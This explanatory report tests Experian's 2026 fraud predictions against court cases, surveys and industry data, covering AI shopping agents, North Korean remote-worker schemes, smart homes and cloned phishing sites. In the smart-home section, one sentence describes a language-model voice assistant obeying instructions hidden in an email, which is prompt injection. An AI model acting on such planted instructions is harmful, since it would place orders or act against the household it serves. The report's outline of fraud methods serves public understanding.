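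In March, a court temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon's platform, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban on 4 August. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking laws, Law360 reports in *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In their view, it is the user who accesses the site, by means of the agent, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

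Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). As Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted in August, the case continues in the lower court, so Amazon could still win.

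Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar this kind of traffic, which is a lot to infer from a decision about a temporary ban. The appeal was about whether a court should keep Perplexity out while the case continues, not whether Amazon has any duty to serve the agent.

The ruling addresses the role of AI agents in commerce, one of the subjects Experian had named. But the deciding question was who accesses a website, and the case did not arise from a wave of agent fraud. A bank could still use the ruling to argue that an agent's payment is the user's own, but a court would not have to agree, because hacking law and payment law define their terms separately.

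### Who pays when an agent purchase goes wrong

According to a TechCrunch report of 18 November, which Landymore links to, more banks were telling customers who use AI agents that they are on their own, even if they get hacked. Such statements do not remove the legal limits on what customers can lose to unauthorized payments, but they suggest how a bank would argue if a customer's agent overspent or paid a fake shop.

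Few consumers would accept that answer. When Experian asked who should reimburse victims of fraud in general, 24% named the bank, 22% named the retailer or platform, and only 5% thought the individual should bear the loss. Pincovski (2026), in *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders*, reports that 31% of 2,000 US adults surveyed for the payment software company Spreedly did not know who is responsible when an AI purchase goes wrong. That result measures public knowledge, and many people would probably be just as unsure about the rules for ordinary card fraud, which are settled.

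In 2026 the payment industry also made decisions, such as the new version of AP2, about the evidence that an agent had permission. These decisions do not settle who bears the loss.

Much of the industry was still discussing who is responsible when an agent makes an unauthorized or mistaken purchase. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists this among the questions that companies have to consider. According to a JPMorganChase research note quoted by American Banker, participants at a payments conference in Europe broadly agreed that existing payment systems can cope when a person approves the purchase, but that the rules for checking intent and assigning liability need real development.

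A regulator or card network could have settled part of the question during these discussions. But Experian's "tipping point" was supposed to produce major decisions, and continued uncertainty among lawyers and bankers is weak support for it. The conversations Experian predicted took place, and the ruling in Amazon's case shows that companies did not need a wave of agent fraud to start them.

### Does Know Your Agent work?

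Experian sells Agent Trust as a remedy for this uncertainty and promotes it in the press release about its 2026 survey. The survey's one figure in favor of such checks is that 91% of businesses that use Know Your Agent tools are confident in them.

The businesses were confident in all 13 security measures in Experian's chart, with scores between 84% and 93%. Asking customers personal questions scored 88%, higher than two-factor authentication at 84%, although criminals can often find the answers online or buy them. This ranking suggests that confidence is not a good guide to effectiveness.

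Experian does not say how many businesses used Know Your Agent tools. The 91% figure could come from as few as 11 businesses, 10 of which were confident. With a random sample that small, the true share could be from about 59% to almost 100%. The group may have been larger, but the whole survey covered only a little over 200 businesses.

A product's users are also biased judges of it, because they chose to buy it and those who lost faith in it may have stopped using it. A manager can see the frauds that a tool stopped but may never learn about the ones it missed. In April 2026, there were few purchases by AI agents to test the product on.

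A proper test would apply the check to a random half of agent orders, then compare fraud and the number of honest customers turned away between the two halves. Low volumes make this difficult. Suppose a shop receives a million orders, agents place 0.4% of them, and 1% of agent orders are fraudulent. Each half of the test would contain 2,000 agent orders. If there were 20 fraudulent orders without the check and 10 with it, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the check had no effect.

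In Arkose's data, agents did not disclose a verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions, so a shop that required one would turn those sessions away. Experian's token could help if the companies behind popular agents adopted it, but a shop that mistook Muse for a person using Chrome would not know to ask for a token.

Large retailers may be able to deal with agent companies directly. Walmart once published guidelines to stop agents from placing orders, eMarketer reported. By Black Friday, it was letting customers use Meta's Muse to find deals through its own Agent Gateway, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). Small shops have less power to negotiate such arrangements, so they have more to gain from a shared identity check if one works.

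## Fake job candidates, smart homes and cloned websites

Employers that hire remotely can struggle to verify who a candidate is, much as shops struggle to tell who is behind an AI agent. Experian predicted that candidates using deepfakes would pass interviews and gain access to companies' systems. Most of the documented cases involve North Korea. According to the FBI, its government has reportedly sent out thousands of people to win remote IT jobs under false names, and their salaries fund its weapons program.

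### How a false identity gets through a remote interview

The worker has to solve four problems, and only one of them may call for a deepfake:

- **Identity.** The worker applies under the name of a real American, using stolen or forged documents. A language model can write a résumé to match the job advertisement.
- **The interview.** The worker can use face-swapping software during the video call. Alternatively, an accomplice can appear on camera while the worker moves the real discussion to a phone call or chat, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes. A hired stand-in can also do the whole interview.
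- **Location.** The employer ships a laptop to an accomplice's home in the United States. The accomplice keeps it online and attaches equipment that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet connection. A home with many such computers is called a "laptop farm".
- **Pay.** A shell company or an accomplice's bank account receives the salary and passes most of it on.

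All of this was happening well before January 2026. The New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* cites May 2022 guidance in which the US government told employers to watch for altered identity documents and requests to ship a laptop to an unexpected address. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the sentencing of an American named Chapman, who had charged North Korean workers $176,850 for running a laptop farm at home.

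Deepfake candidates had also appeared before the forecast. Fortune (2025) reported in April that about 17% of hiring managers surveyed by the career site Resume Genius said they had met candidates who used deepfakes to alter their video interviews. The security company Pindrop found about 100 fake identities among 827 applications for one developer job. On the day Experian published its forecast, Gerut wrote that this threat had "already materialized".

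### The North Korean cases of 2026

Prosecutors brought or finished several large cases during the year:

- **Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang** received prison sentences of 9 years and nearly 8 years in April. They and their partners used the identities of at least 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 companies, and the scheme earned North Korea over $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.
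- **Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince** each received 18 months for running separate laptop farms. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* puts the total at almost 70 companies and $1.2 million.
- **Oleksandr Didenko**, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities, received 5 years. Workers used those identities to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.
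- **Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo** face charges that they helped workers earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026, as Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports. No court has yet convicted them.

On 13 October, the Justice Department (2026) announced the charges against Bostelle and Pena and reported that agents had searched suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices. Agents went to more than 40 homes there, compared with nearly 30 laptop farms across 16 states in 2025. The increase reflects more police work and does not necessarily mean there was more fraud.

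The three cases with a revenue figure total just over $9 million over several years. The US Treasury estimates that North Korea's IT worker schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. Prosecutors have therefore dealt with only a small part of the problem.

Experian predicted that the fraud would escalate in 2026, but neither the cases nor the Treasury's estimate can show whether it did. The estimate is for 2024, and the Wangs' scheme ended in October of that year. Workers hired in 2026 may not appear in court records for years.

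The cases support Experian's warning about access to sensitive systems. Legal fees, network repairs and other damage cost the Wangs' victims at least $3 million. In early 2024, a worker abroad opened a California defense contractor's files and took technical data subject to US export controls.

### Deepfakes or hired stand-ins?

In January 2026, Jason Rebholz, the head of the small company Evoke Security, interviewed a candidate called Kenta for a research job. Kenta took 30 to 45 seconds to switch on the camera and appeared against a virtual background with an oddly soft face. Rebholz recorded part of the call, and the detection company Moveris put the chance of face-swapping at 95%, according to IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026). An executive at another identity-checking company called it a "low-effort attempt" and doubted that North Korea was behind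 it.

Kenta's deepfake failed, but employers are much more likely to notice and report bad deepfakes than good ones. Court cases also tend to miss live deepfakes, because laptops and bank transfers leave evidence prosecutors can use, while a face swap in an unrecorded interview leaves almost none. Live deepfakes may therefore be more common and more successful than the known cases suggest.

Even so, the 2026 warnings put more emphasis on people. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued by Japan's Ministry of Finance jointly with other governments, says the workers increasingly use stand-ins for job interviews and even for in-person meetings. It mentions manipulated video only as one of several warning signs.

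The FBI's advisory of October 2026, which Greig quotes, describes a business that relies largely on cheap labor. North Korean workers pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply "manually" to as many jobs as possible and to attend interviews. Increasingly, they also pay freelancers a fraction of the salary to do the job itself. If live deepfakes reliably got candidates hired, the North Koreans would have less reason to pay other people to attend interviews.

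Stand-ins can also pass checks that software cannot. In July 2025, the FBI (2025) advised employers to require drug tests or fingerprinting in person where possible. By October 2026, North Korean workers were paying Americans to take urine tests and submit fingerprints for them. The FBI had also suggested asking candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt AI-generated video but does not expose a human stand-in. Its advice to compare pictures from the interview with later meetings is more useful, but it fails if the same stand-in attends them all.

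AI helps fake candidates with their paperwork. The joint alert warns that language models can produce convincing profiles in a second language, and the FBI says the services American accomplices provide include help with buying access to AI models. Ordinary applicants use AI too, which makes fakes harder to spot. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) reports that a single advertisement for a remote newsroom job attracted AI-written applications and an impersonator.

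Complaint data add little evidence about fake job candidates. The FBI received 691 AI-related employment complaints in 2025, with losses of $12.6 million, out of 24,688 employment complaints in all. Many of those came from people in their teens and twenties, so a lot of them are probably from job seekers cheated by fake employers. The FBI notes that impostors in interviews usually want access to a company's network, which causes no immediate loss to report.

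Experian's hiring prediction mostly described an existing trend. Its newer claim was that deepfakes would pass interviews in real time, but there is little public evidence from 2026 that most impostors got hired this way. Peters came closer in the interview with Gerut, saying that people "may offer their services to get through a technical interview".

### Can a smart home be held to ransom?

Households control smart locks, cameras and voice assistants through online accounts, so a burglar may need only a password. Many people reuse passwords, and criminals can try those stolen from one site on another. With access to the account, a criminal could learn when the family is out and unlock the door, or record them through a camera and demand money to keep the video private. The criminal could also change the password and the heating settings, then demand a ransom. A voice assistant with a saved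 payment card might place orders, and one built on a language model might also follow instructions hidden in an email it reads aloud, an attack called prompt injection.

Real intrusions have usually been less ambitious. Trend Micro's *Hacker Compromised Family's Wi-Fi, Taunted Family With Thermostat, Camera for 24 Hours* describes an older case in which a stranger kept turning up a couple's heating and talked to them through their camera. The couple used Nest devices. Google, which owns Nest, said nobody had breached Nest and that the intruder had probably used compromised passwords. The intruder frightened the couple, but Trend Micro mentions no demand for money.

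Most intruders already have some access, according to Fox News' *Smart home hacking fears*. They may be former partners or roommates who still know the login, and often they do no technical hacking. CyberGuy's *Smart home hacking fears*, the same article on another site, describes blackmailers who claim to have hacked a family's cameras, and says that most of them have no access. People who pay them can therefore lose money even though no camera was hacked.

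Criminals do exploit home devices on a large scale, but to disguise their location. Malware called BadBox 2.0 infected more than a million streaming devices, TV boxes and other smart products, according to *That $29 Smart Device May Cost You More Than You Think*, an article by the home-security company Alert 360. An infected device works normally while it relays criminals' internet traffic, so a fraudster abroad appears to be in an American home. This defeats the same location checks that a laptop farm does. The fraud hits someone else's bank account or a shop, so the device's owner may lose nothing.

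That is a real link between smart homes and fraud, but it differs from Experian's prediction that criminals will watch households, hijack doors and use "new forms of ransomware". There are few, if any, well-documented cases from 2026 of a household losing money in one of those ways. Wall Street Journal reporters bought five cheap smart devices in June 2026 to investigate the risks but, as with the tests of shopping agents, finding a weakness in a device doesn't show that criminals have exploited it.

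However, the lack of cases is weak evidence that such losses did not happen, because the FBI has no category for smart-home crime. It would probably count a ransom demand over a camera among its extortion complaints, which numbered more than 89,000 in 2025. A burglary through a smart lock might appear only in local police records.

Stolen passwords and infected devices were familiar problems before 2026, and neither requires AI. The prediction of ransomware for the home was more original, but it has little support so far. Experian also listed humanoid robots among the devices that criminals would exploit, though it described their use as still "coming". A robot with cameras and hands could do more damage than a hijacked doorbell because it could open a door from the inside. But few households own one, so the warning was speculation about a later year rather than a forecast that could be tested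 in 2026.

### How a cloned website works and why it returns

Copying a website's appearance is easy because every visitor's browser downloads the text, images and layout to display the page. A criminal saves these files, changes the login or payment form to send visitors' entries to the criminal, and puts the copy online at a similar address. Phishing kits automate most of these steps. Some kits also pass the password to the real site immediately, then prompt the victim for the one-time code that site sends.

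The criminal then has to bring people to the copy, usually through emails, text messages or advertisements. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, collects reports of phishing and publishes findings from its member companies. In its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), one member reports that phishing by text message rose 40% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Another found that threats in advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other platforms rose 571%, but it doesn't give the number of advertisements, and a small starting number can produce a large percentage rise. Criminals have also imitated the FBI's complaint site, and the FBI now reminds victims to use only the genuine address.

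A company that finds a copy of its site can ask the hosting provider or the seller of the web address to remove it. But the criminal still has the files after the page is removed and can upload them elsewhere under a new address. New addresses are cheap, and the company has to find each new copy and file another request.

Takedowns can still do lasting damage. The operators of Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that criminals can rent, responded to disruption by changing hosting providers and how they registered web addresses. The sites came back, as Experian said they do, but Microsoft judged in early 2026 that the service had only partly recovered.

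### More phishing sites than in winter, fewer than a year earlier

The quarterly counts come from the APWG's report for the second quarter of 2026 and a February press release from APWG (2026).

| Quarter | Phishing sites reported |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| July to September 2025 | 892,494 |
| October to December 2025 | 853,244 |
| January to March 2026 | 971,181 |
| April to June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

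The number rose by about 25% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which seems to support Experian's forecast, but it was still 5% lower than in the second quarter of 2025. The APWG counted 425,808 in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023, when it counted 597,789. The annual total rose only slightly, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025.

Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows a steeper increase of 43%, from 1.54 million phishing reports in February to April 2026 to 2.20 million in May to July. These figures count reports, and several people may report the same site. The APWG's figures also depend on reporting, and some email systems block users from forwarding phishing messages to it.

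Neither source measures whether cloned sites "overwhelm" fraud teams. The APWG found phishing sites imitating 941 brands in the second quarter, but half of those brands faced five attacks or fewer, too few to overwhelm a company. The burden must be much heavier for the relatively few brands that criminals copy most. Online shops, which Experian expected to suffer significant losses, were the target of only 5.2% of the attacks one APWG member recorded, compared with 29.1% for webmail and other online software.

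There is little evidence on AI's role in this. APWG quoted the view that phishing kits and AI make gangs more efficient in its report on the third quarter of 2025, but its report on the second quarter of 2026 has no figures on AI. Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing complaints the FBI received in 2025 (about 0.4%) mentioned AI. As with romance scams, victims can rarely tell whether AI was used, so the true share is almost certainly higher.

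The nearly flat totals for 2024 and 2025 are more informative. AI tools for building websites improved greatly in those years, yet the number of phishing sites hardly grew. Kits had already made sites easy to copy, so AI may help criminals more with writing the messages that lure people to a site than with building it. Experian wrote that cloned sites would "continue" to cause losses, so this part of its forecast described a problem its customers already had.
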